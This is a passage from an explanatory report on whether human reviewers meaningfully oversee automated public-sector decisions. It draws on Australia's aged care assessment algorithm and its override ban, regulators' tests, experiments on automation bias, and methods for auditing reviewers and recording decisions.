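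Some of those provisional payments would go to households whose income had risen. The agency therefore needs legal authority to make them, and it should tell households in its letter whether they may have to repay the money.

An agency has to plan a manual substitute for each step of the process, including the notices, because a backup way to apply is not enough. CMS required the WISeR companies to accept requests by phone, fax and post as a backup, but the New Jersey backlog was in decision letters, at the end of the process. Before launch, the agency also has to run the whole manual process for a day to find where it fails.

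## Giving reviewers the power to override

In the invented heating allowance, seven reviewers could read all 20,000 refusals, but the agency would still send out 2,000 wrong ones a year if none of the reviewers could override a refusal, that is, replace a result they know is wrong. Besides an override button, a reviewer of the widow's refusal needs authority, which under the invented Act means being a delegate. She also needs about 30 minutes rather than 3.6, the source information (here, the tax register), and enough understanding of the system to know that its matching tool sometimes confuses two people with similar names. Finally, she must be free to disagree without getting a worse performance rating or an evening of extra paperwork.

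If one of these conditions is missing, the others help very little. A delegate who has half an hour but no access to the tax register can only reread the wrong figure. Freedom to disagree is the hardest condition to check because no delegation or contract records it, so an agency has to find out what happens to the people who override decisions.

### How regulators test involvement

In its guidance on AI, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, to consider all the input data and any other relevant factors, and to have the authority and competence to reject it. The Dutch data protection authority published similar guidance in 2025 under the EU's stricter Article 22, with questions for organisations about people, technology and design, process, and governance. It warns that time pressure or a confusing screen can undermine a review even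 when staff are competent.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, is more doubtful about review in general. In a 2025 paper on human oversight, it argued that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are too optimistic. Its advice was for both the companies that build the systems and the organisations that use them.

In a 2021 report to the state parliament, the Ombudsman of New South Wales applied administrative law to the problem. The state's revenue agency had used an automated process to take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts. After complaints, it had an employee approve the orders in batches. Someone approving a batch can't consider whether a particular order will leave a debtor unable to pay rent. In the Ombudsman's view, an official who lacks the time, expertise or practical freedom to reject the machine's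 output has not exercised the power the statute gave her, and the decision may be unlawful even though she approved it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

| Test | Question it settles | If the review fails the test |
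|---|---|---|
| ICO | Was a person meaningfully involved in the decision? | The UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions apply |
| Dutch authority | Was the intervention more than symbolic? | Article 22 generally prohibits the decision |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Would oversight work in practice? | Nothing directly, since the paper is advice |
| NSW Ombudsman | Did an official exercise the legal power? | The decision may be unlawful |
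| AI Act, Article 14 | Does the product let people oversee it? | The supplier has breached the Act |

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber argued that a team of employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. An agency that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that the review was real, and a log of clicks on "approve" won't be enough.

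Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not stop an agency from buying a system with a working override button and forbidding its staff to press it, a gap that the other tests cover. Article 26 requires the agency to give overseers the authority to intervene. Australia's health department restricted overrides in a similar way for an aged care assessment tool.

### Australia's aged care algorithm

An assessor interviews older Australians who want publicly funded help at home and enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which includes 11 clinically validated questionnaires and tests. Two algorithms then use the answers. One determines whether the person qualifies and for how much funding, and the other sets the priority category, which affects how long the person waits.

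The funding algorithm works in three steps, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law. It first identifies what the person can do unaided, then how far existing help meets their needs, and finally any "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others with similar needs. The main programme, Support at Home, has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can raise or lower a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an analysis critical of the tool.

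Assessors could originally accept or adjust the result under official guidance of May 2025, as HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reported. The tool had buttons for overrides. On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department released a new edition of the assessment manual. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend short-term care, such as end-of-life support, or residential care, but they had to accept its result for ongoing help at home. They could not, for instance, move somebody from level 3 to level 4.

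The department described this change as a clarification. In talking points for calls to the assessment organisations, it said that the Aged Care Rules 2025 do "not allow for an ongoing classification different to the IAT Outcome". The government wrote those rules and could have included an exception. A delegate still formally makes the decision, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) describes clinical delegates as able to approve people for every classification level. For ongoing home support, however, a delegate can approve only the level that the algorithm has produced.

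The evidence for removing human judgement was thin. In 2023 the department ran a three-month trial that collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It did not assess whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. The consultants thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding, and urged the department to validate the data further. Some of the data were sparse, with fewer than 3% of the assessments including the scales for incontinence or depression in old age, probably because few people met the criteria for them.

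The department's stronger evidence comes from the period that followed. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

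### Complaints, reviews and the Ombudsman's findings

By early 2026 the complaints had reached Parliament. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that on 9 February the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care". Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told journalists that the group had intended assessors' notes and adjustments to count. She called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of that intention (HelloCare, 2026).

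A person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department for a review. About 800 people did so in the first months. While the Ombudsman was investigating, the consumer website Aged Care Guide reported that reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had come from people with no legal standing.

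Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they judged, or 24% of all 541 cases on the list. Neither figure estimates the algorithm's error rate, because people who are satisfied don't ask for a review and some people with wrong results give up. But the 59% does show that many people who persisted had a good case. Since the rules don't allow a level other than the one the algorithm calculates, the reviewers presumably got different results mainly by correcting the answers that went into it. Such corrections would do little for a person whose answers were all accurate but whose needs the formula underrates.

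The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April. Weeks before the override disappeared, he had warned in *What if the computer is wrong?* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) that agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the inquiry and called for human oversight. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, wanted him to examine the algorithm, which a society of geriatric medicine had described as not clinically robust.

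In June Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced the Restoring Human Override bill in the Senate, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). Opposition to the ban on overrides was unusually broad, and 21 federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter. In July the government offered a smaller change that would let assessors refer wrong results to the department.

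The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October 2026, makes ten recommendations and finds that the department administered the system unreasonably. The public could not find an adequate explanation of how an assessor's answers lead to a result. The department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, citing the Guardian. It had also made too little use of complaints to find faults, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

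Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as writing that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...". He also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation.

In the internal papers, an official discussing one of those recommendations two weeks before the launch wrote that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official added that the rules omitted the regression equations behind the compounding factors, so nobody outside could have recalculated a classification from the rules alone. The department did not publish information about the algorithm until 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman, who described the tool as a "technological black box", welcomed the release but could not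 yet say whether it would let experts reproduce results.

The investigation did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so nobody knows how often the tool gives older people too little or too much. The Ombudsman found faults in the tool's design, oversight and legal basis, and recommended an independent clinical evaluation. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) went further and listed the tool among features of the programme that it said were hastening older people's decline and their entry into residential care. The list also includes co-payments and rising prices, so it does not show how much harm the tool does.

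The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this without committing to act, and pointed to its narrower route for complex cases. The Senate committee examining the programme made a similar recommendation, one of 19, in an interim report in November, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The ministers have promised an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

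| Rule or proposal | Who may change a home-support result | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of May 2025 | The assessor | The assessor's judgement, including the person's goals |
| Since 1 November 2025 | A reviewer in the department | The person asks within 28 days |
| Planned for January 2027 | The department, after a referral | Exceptional circumstances |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |

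The referral route lets the assessor object, but somebody who has not met the applicant then makes the decision, and the applicant has to wait for it. Its one advantage over the Ombudsman's proposal is that a single team would probably treat similar cases more consistently than hundreds of delegates would.

### Arguments for barring overrides

The department's main argument is that people with similar needs should receive the same funding wherever they live and whoever interviews them. If assessors could adjust results, a generous one would move people up a level and a strict one would not, and someone who brought an articulate daughter to the interview might receive A$10,000 more a year. There is evidence for this worry from bail decisions, where the economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode a tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white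 defendants with similar risk scores.

But the ban makes only the formula uniform. The answers still come from an interview, and each of the 11 instruments has its own margin of error. If two assessors rate the same man's memory differently, the algorithm will award him different amounts of money. The ban may also lead assessors to use their discretion where nobody can see it. An assessor who thinks the formula underrates a client, and knows which answers raise the level, has a reason to shade those answers, whereas an override would have left a record of the disagreement.

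Equal treatment also requires the formula to suit different groups equally well. According to the department's papers, assessors cannot override the result for First Nations people either, though they can use culturally appropriate instruments. Assessors rarely used one of these, a cognitive test developed with Indigenous people in the Kimberley region, in the first half of the 2023 trial, until the department reminded them of its importance. If gaps like this make the formula fit First Nations people badly, the ban on overrides that protects them from biased assessors also stops good assessors from correcting their results.

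Control of the budget is a more serious argument, because aged care money is limited and assessors don't have to find it. About 390,000 people had ongoing packages in June 2026. If assessors raised 5% of them by one level, the 19,500 upgrades would cost between A$103 million and A$390 million a year. According to the MP Rebekha Sharkie, the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. That would have covered the upgrades, but the government could not count on an underspend every year.

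A government can limit the cost of overrides without banning them. It could set aside a fixed sum for upgrades and require a second delegate to approve any increase of more than one level. These limits would block some justified upgrades, but fewer than a ban, which would block them all.

Overrides of priority are harder to defend, because moving one person up the queue delays others. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of support in June. An assessor sees one client and can't compare her with the rest. The central team that the government plans for referrals seems better placed to judge priority, provided it works quickly enough for somebody with motor neurone disease.

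Much of the disagreement depends on whether assessors are usually right when they disagree with the algorithm. The ban does real harm if they are, but spares many people an arbitrary result if they aren't. Trials of human review, which the next section examines, have had mixed results for other tools, and there has been no such trial for the IAT. The department could collect the evidence at little cost by asking each assessor to record the level she would have chosen, leaving the algorithm's result in place for a trial period, and comparing both levels with the care that people turn out to need.

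When an assessor overrides a result for short-term or residential care, the tool already prompts them for a reason, and the department monitors how assessors use the function. Extending this function to home support would give the department a list, sorted by reason, of cases in which a trained person had met the applicant and thought the formula was wrong. That list would help the department improve the formula.

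Logs would also address much of the worry about inconsistent assessors. In the invented allowance, seven reviewers share the 20,000 refusals, or about 2,860 each. If the agency assigns the files at random and the reviewers are equally careful, each should change about 10% of them. Chance would rarely move anyone's rate below 8% or above 12%. A manager who saw one reviewer at 3% and another at 18% would know that they were applying different standards, though she would have to read some files to learn which was wrong.

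### Screens and targets that discourage dissent

Logging reviewers' disagreements can also discourage them from disagreeing. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which case an immigration official should take up next and what to do about it. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals and other documents through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reason, but they could accept one by clicking a button, without explaining why.

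The Home Office said that the tool follows rules and does not learn from data, and that officials review every recommendation. That may be true, and a written reason for departing from a recommendation is useful. But the screen always made it quicker to accept a recommendation than to depart from it. The Home Office declined to comment on whether this biased officials towards accepting.

Even a little extra work for each override adds up. In the invented allowance, a reviewer reads 12 refusals a day and should override slightly more than one of them. If writing the reason takes ten minutes, a careful reviewer will finish about 100 fewer files a year than a colleague who reads just as carefully but lets the wrong refusals stand. If managers judge reviewers by files closed, the colleague will look better than the careful reviewer, and someone who stops checking the tax register will look better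 still.

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks had the formal power to change the category, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation's explanations included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019.

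The Australian department may be creating a similar pressure. Assessors work for organisations under contract, and the department announced that it would monitor overrides as part of managing those contracts. It promised a supportive and educational approach while people adjusted to the new rules. Even so, the organisations learn that the department will ask about overrides but not about acceptances. If Parliament restored the power to override and the monitoring stayed the same, assessors might use it about as often as the Polish clerks did.

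An agency can keep the written reasons for overrides and remove most of the imbalance by also asking reviewers to enter something when they accept a result. Reviewers would soon fill a free-text box with stock phrases, so the agency should ask for a fact they can get only by checking. For the heating allowance, it could be the date of birth on the tax record used for the income figure. The widow's reviewer would type a date that differs by one digit from the one on the application, and the system could compare the two. At two minutes for each of the 18,000 correct refusals, this would take 600 hours a year, less than half of one reviewer's time.

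## Testing whether human review catches errors

A reviewer may miss a wrong refusal even with half an hour, access to the tax register and the power to override it. Researchers have tested how well people check or use algorithmic advice in laboratories, a courtroom and child protection offices. Some found that the people added nothing, while others found that people and software together did better than either alone.

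### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, thinks lawmakers have wrongly assumed that most people can oversee algorithms effectively. His 2021 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, stress that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

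Green finds a weakness in each of three approaches to human oversight. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial systems, because an official already makes the final decision. Discretion helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, but in most of the studies he cites they rejected accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. Policies on meaningful involvement usually call for overseers who understand the algorithm, but explanations sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

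He also sees a contradiction in adopting software because it predicts better than the staff, then asking the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. He thinks requiring human review can even do harm, because it reassures the public about a bad tool and shifts blame to its operators. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

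Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would publish a report showing that the tool suits the decision, that it is reliable, and that people can oversee it. Evidence on oversight would come from experiments, first with members of the public and later with officials. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology.

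He would give software a smaller part in decisions that need more discretion. In the invented heating allowance, a well-tested program could apply the income ceiling with little human involvement. Officials would decide hardship claims, using an algorithm to help only if trials showed that it improved their decisions.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that besides correcting errors, a person may be there to treat the applicant with dignity, to answer for the result or to slow the process down. On that view, an agency could keep a reviewer who catches few errors. But a widow could then be treated with dignity and still be refused money she is owed.

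Another reply is that Green tests only the person who judges a particular result when the algorithm produces it. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) argues that people outside the direct algorithmic process also influence outcomes in public services. One example is the official who sets the cut-off for the fraud flag. Evidence that reviewers miss errors in individual files does little to show whether lawyers can spot an unlawful rule, and Green's own proposal relies on people at that earlier stage.

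Evidence that reviewers catch errors would be the hardest objection for Green to answer. He acknowledges one such case, in Allegheny County, and expects that better design could improve oversight somewhat. Several of the studies below appeared after his article.

### Experiments on following advice

Some of the clearest demonstrations of automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give wrong advice and compare people's decisions with a known answer. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*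 (2025) cites the study as evidence that experience does not protect people from the bias, although the very experienced radiologists were misled less often than the inexperienced ones.

Errors in a language model's advice can also mislead the people reviewing it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Comparable trials with government officials are scarce, but a case handler who reads a fluent summary of a medical report without opening the report is in a similar position to the doctors.

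Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people judged teachers after reading a prediction of poor performance that other evidence contradicted. Some participants were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This doesn't show that they checked the advice well, since they may have trusted both sources too much.

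The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whichever source it came from. The researchers call this selective adherence. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from minorities. The researchers suspect that it had made officials more alert to discrimination, so the result may not hold at other times. All three experiments used fictional cases.

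In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers needed guidance on when to override the AI.

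Professionals in a company may differ from officials with a legal duty to treat people equally. But officials would face the same obstacle, because discrimination often shows only as a pattern across many cases. If the invented allowance system wrongly refused one in ten applicants from one district and one in five from another, a reviewer couldn't see the difference in any single file. An agency needs to compare refusals by group as well as ask reviewers to be fair.

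### Trials in court and child protection

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers showed a judge the recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of real bail hearings. The tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns these scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit.

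The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of the 943 cases where the judge had not seen it and 76% of the 948 cases where the judge had. The share of people given cash bail was about 25% in both groups. The advice therefore changed some individual decisions but not how strict the judge was overall.

It is harder to establish whether the recommendations improved the decisions, because nobody can know whether someone who received cash bail would have missed court if released without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) address this by using the random assignment of recommendations to cases, which should leave about the same number of people who would miss court if released in the groups with and without a recommendation.

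Suppose the judge releases 120 of these people without deposits when the recommendation is hidden, and 100 when it is visible. The recommendation has then helped the judge identify 20 more, whatever the total number is. The same reasoning gives the change in mistakes about people who would have turned up. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The error rate did not change. Following the tool without a judge would have produced significantly more errors for missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model also made the decisions worse, although models have improved a good deal since then. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient, and this evidence suggests that leniency was often right. Green's review, however, found that judges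 in other American courts frequently overrode recommendations in order to detain people.

These were interim data on one judge, and the analysis considers only whether the judge predicted misconduct correctly, not the harm detention does to the accused. The result is still consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, which concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

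Larger benefits appeared in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of suspected abuse or neglect in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each family. For a random share of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted the score in at least 73% of those decisions and could ignore it.

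Children in families for whom the score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, according to the February 2026 version of the paper (an earlier version gave 29%). The teams made better choices about which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or simply picking those with high scores. The researchers read the teams' discussion notes and concluded that the score drew attention to facts it did not contain, such as a recent change in the household.

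The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have performed alone, and found that workers with the score would probably have been more accurate and fairer. Gaps in harm between groups of children also halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

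*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a second randomised trial, also found benefits, but through a different mechanism. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score sent more of the highest-risk children into foster care and services, and changed their decisions little for other children. The county later received fewer maltreatment reports about children whose supervisors had seen the score, and the trial found no sign that the score widened racial disparities. Fewer reports are weaker evidence of benefit than fewer injuries, because teachers and neighbours have less to report about a child who no longer lives at home.

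### Records from Allegheny, Poland and Catalonia

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally tested whether staff would catch errors. The county's child protection hotline has used a risk score since 2016, and after the launch the fault made the software display wrong scores for some families. The call workers did not know about the fault, but they could still read the families' records themselves. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones displayed.

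The workers were less likely to follow a displayed score when it was wrong, even where rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring it. This is better evidence than a laboratory experiment can offer, because the workers were deciding about real children and did not know anyone would study these decisions.

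This evidence covers only one kind of error. The researchers called a score wrong if it differed from the model's intended output, but that output could also be mistaken. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), published by the county's human services department, the first version of the model predicted new reports about a child as well as removal from the home. Later versions stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A worker who rejected a correctly calculated score in the early years may therefore have had a good reason.

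In Poland, as the previous section described, clerks changed the software's category for fewer than one jobseeker in 100. Prison staff in Catalonia also rarely departed from their software's ratings. They use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or break the terms of release, and those ratings influence decisions on leave and parole. Staff departed from the algorithm's rating in 3.2% of cases, according to a 2021 investigation by the newspaper La Vanguardia.

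Such a low figure may mean that staff defer to the tool, or that the tool is usually right. Manuel Portela, Carlos Castillo and colleagues tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi on members of the public, students and professionals, some of whom used the tool at work. All the groups predicted reoffending more accurately when they used it. Some deference in Catalonia is therefore probably sensible, although the experiment can't show how much.

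### Why the findings differ

| Setting | Evidence besides the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | An image that is hard to interpret | Accuracy fell sharply when the advice was wrong |
| Teacher evaluation, the Netherlands | Written evidence against the prediction | No more deference to an algorithm than to an expert |
| Hiring and lending, Italy and Germany | Details of individual applicants | Professionals followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice |
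| Bail hearings, Wisconsin | The hearing itself | The judge's error rate did not change |
| Child protection, Colorado | The new allegation, family records and colleagues' views | Fewer injuries |
| Child protection, Allegheny | Family records that the fault had not affected | Workers followed wrong scores less often |

People did best when they had evidence that the software lacked and could read it easily. The radiologists had the image, but they had to interpret the same faint shapes that the system had apparently judged. A call worker who sees a family's history can notice when a score doesn't fit it. The widow's case is one of the easier ones, because a reviewer only has to check whether the date of birth on the tax record matches hers.

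Whether human review helps also depends on whether the person or the software is more accurate alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve results when people were more accurate than the software and worsen them when the software was more accurate. Adding a person can therefore improve decisions about hardship but make arithmetic less accurate. A reviewer of the allowance should check whose income the system used and leave the comparison with the ceiling to the software.

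Training seems to matter less, since the most experienced radiologists and the doctors with AI training still followed wrong advice. The task may explain some of the remaining difference, because the social workers discussed each family in a team, while most of the experiments tested people deciding alone. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams did more to reduce disparities. An agency could do something similar at low cost by having two reviewers discuss any case that either finds doubtful.

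### What the override rate leaves out

The easiest figure to collect about reviewers is the override rate, the share of reviewed results that they change. Regulators have encouraged agencies to look at it. Green notes that under European and British guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. A manager who wants to prove that the review is real might therefore ask for more overrides.

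In the invented allowance, the system recommends 20,000 refusals a year, of which 2,000 are wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturn 2% of the 18,000 right ones. They correct 1,200 refusals and wrongly change 360, which makes 1,560 changes, or 7.8%. In general:

override rate = (share of refusals that are wrong × share of those caught) + (share that are right × share of those overturned)

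Here that is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078. Many other combinations give the same 7.8%:

| Reviewers (invented) | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | All changes | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: catch 60%, wrongly overturn 2% | 1,200 | 360 | 1,560 | 1,160 |
| Careless: catch 30%, wrongly overturn 5.3% | 600 | 960 | 1,560 | 2,360 |
| Random: change 7.8% of all files | 156 | 1,404 | 1,560 | 3,248 |

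If the agency had issued every refusal without review, it would have made 2,000 errors. The careless team's review is worse than no review, and random changes are worse still, but a manager who sees only the override rate can't tell these teams apart. An override target would reward any team that met it, including one that changed files at random.

If both kinds of error count equally, the careful team reduces errors only while more than 3.2% of the system's refusals are wrong. If a better matching tool cut that share to 2%, or 400 refusals, the team would fix 240 of them but wrongly overturn 392 correct refusals, leaving the agency with 552 errors instead of 400.

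Few agencies should treat wrong refusals and wrong grants as equally bad, however. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad, the same review is worthwhile as long as at least 0.7% of refusals are wrong.

A very low override rate limits how many errors reviewers could have caught, because they can't correct more results than they change. If 10% of the Polish program's categories had been wrong, clerks who changed fewer than 1% could have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that review reduces errors. The Wisconsin judge departed from the visible recommendation in 24% of cases, but the overall error rate was the same as without the tool.

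### Planting known errors

An agency can give its reviewers cases whose right answer it already knows and measure how many wrong refusals they catch. Airports use this method on baggage screeners. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener stops the bag, and then displays a message that it was a test.

For the invented allowance, an experienced official would first investigate past refusals fully, opening the registers and calling the applicant if necessary. The official would then turn the refusals that prove wrong into test cases, changing the names and dates. Together, the cases should contain the mistakes the system really makes, such as counting another person's income, using last year's pension or ignoring a comment about hardship.

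The software then adds these files to the ordinary queue without marking them, and blocks any resulting notice or payment. Each file also needs matching register entries, or the reviewer will recognise the test as soon as she looks up the tax record. Managers should tell staff that some files are tests and, afterwards, which ones they missed and why.

Test cases should be rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. A training day on which half the files are wrong would therefore make reviewers look better than they are. Adding 200 planted errors to the year's 20,000 refusals raises the share of wrong files only from 10% to about 11%.

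Those 200 planted files would take 100 hours to review. If reviewers caught 120 of them, the agency could estimate that they catch 60% of such errors, give or take 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to judge the team but not individual reviewers. Each of the seven reviewers would see about 29 planted files, so someone who normally catches 60% of errors could score anywhere from about 42% to 78% by chance. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer after one year would often be punishing someone for bad luck.

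Planted errors don't show how often reviewers overturn a correct refusal. To measure that, a second official can investigate 200 of the real overrides, which takes another 100 hours. In the worked example, about 77% of those overrides would turn out to be justified. The two checks together take less than a seventh of one reviewer's working year.

The agency could use the same files to test how working conditions affect review. It could hide the system's recommendation on a random half of the planted files until the reviewer has recorded her own view, a method that Green lists as promising. With 100 files in each half, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. The agency could also compare reviews given 30 minutes per file with reviews given 3.6 minutes.

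The agency should run this comparison before launch, because a hurried review can be worse than none. Reviewers who caught only 10% of the wrong refusals and overturned 2% of the right ones would correct 200 errors but introduce 360 new ones. If the accountable official has set a minimum catch rate in writing beforehand, such a result would require her to add staff or stop the automated refusals. The internal auditor should choose the planted files, because the system owner would be testing his own process.

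Planting test cases has a limit that better statistics can't remove, because the agency decides which answers are correct. If officials running Australia's Robodebt scheme had planted test cases, they would probably have marked a debt based on averaged income as correct, and a reviewer who rejected it would have failed the test. Some of the answers therefore have to come from outside the agency. For Robodebt, they could have come from the tribunal members who were setting aside those debts from 2017.

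## Recording each decision

An agency needs a decision record for each automated decision, which stores the inputs, the system version, the output, the human actions, the reasons and the notice. Suppose a widow appeals because an agency wrongly refused her heating allowance. The tribunal member can find the error only by seeing whose income the agency used. By the time of the appeal, the registers may have changed, and the official who reviewed the case will have read hundreds of other files.

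### Logs, audit trails and decision records

A technical log lists events that software records as it runs, such as a query to the tax register that took 310 milliseconds. Engineers use it to find faults. An audit trail is a protected history of who created, viewed, changed or approved something, and when. Auditors use it to check, for instance, whether somebody loosened the matching tolerance without approval. The decision record collects everything that bears on one person's case, which is why reviewers, appeal bodies and courts need it. In the widow's case, the log would show that the register query worked and the audit trail would show that a delegate accepted the refusal, but only the decision record would show that the income belonged to a woman with a different date of birth.

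Agencies don't all use these terms in the same way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, distinguishes the "audit trail" from the statement of reasons, the plain-language explanation that the applicant receives. The audit trail is a fuller account that the system generates from its rules and the facts of each case. Users should not be able to alter it, but officials may edit the statement to make it easier to understand. An agency that allows such edits should store the exact letter it sent so that people can compare it with the decision.

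A hash chain can expose tampering. The software calculates a short code for each record from its contents and the previous record's code. If somebody changes an old record, its code no longer fits the rest of the chain. An insider with enough access could recalculate every later code, so the agency should regularly send the latest code to an outside body, such as the audit office.

### A completed record

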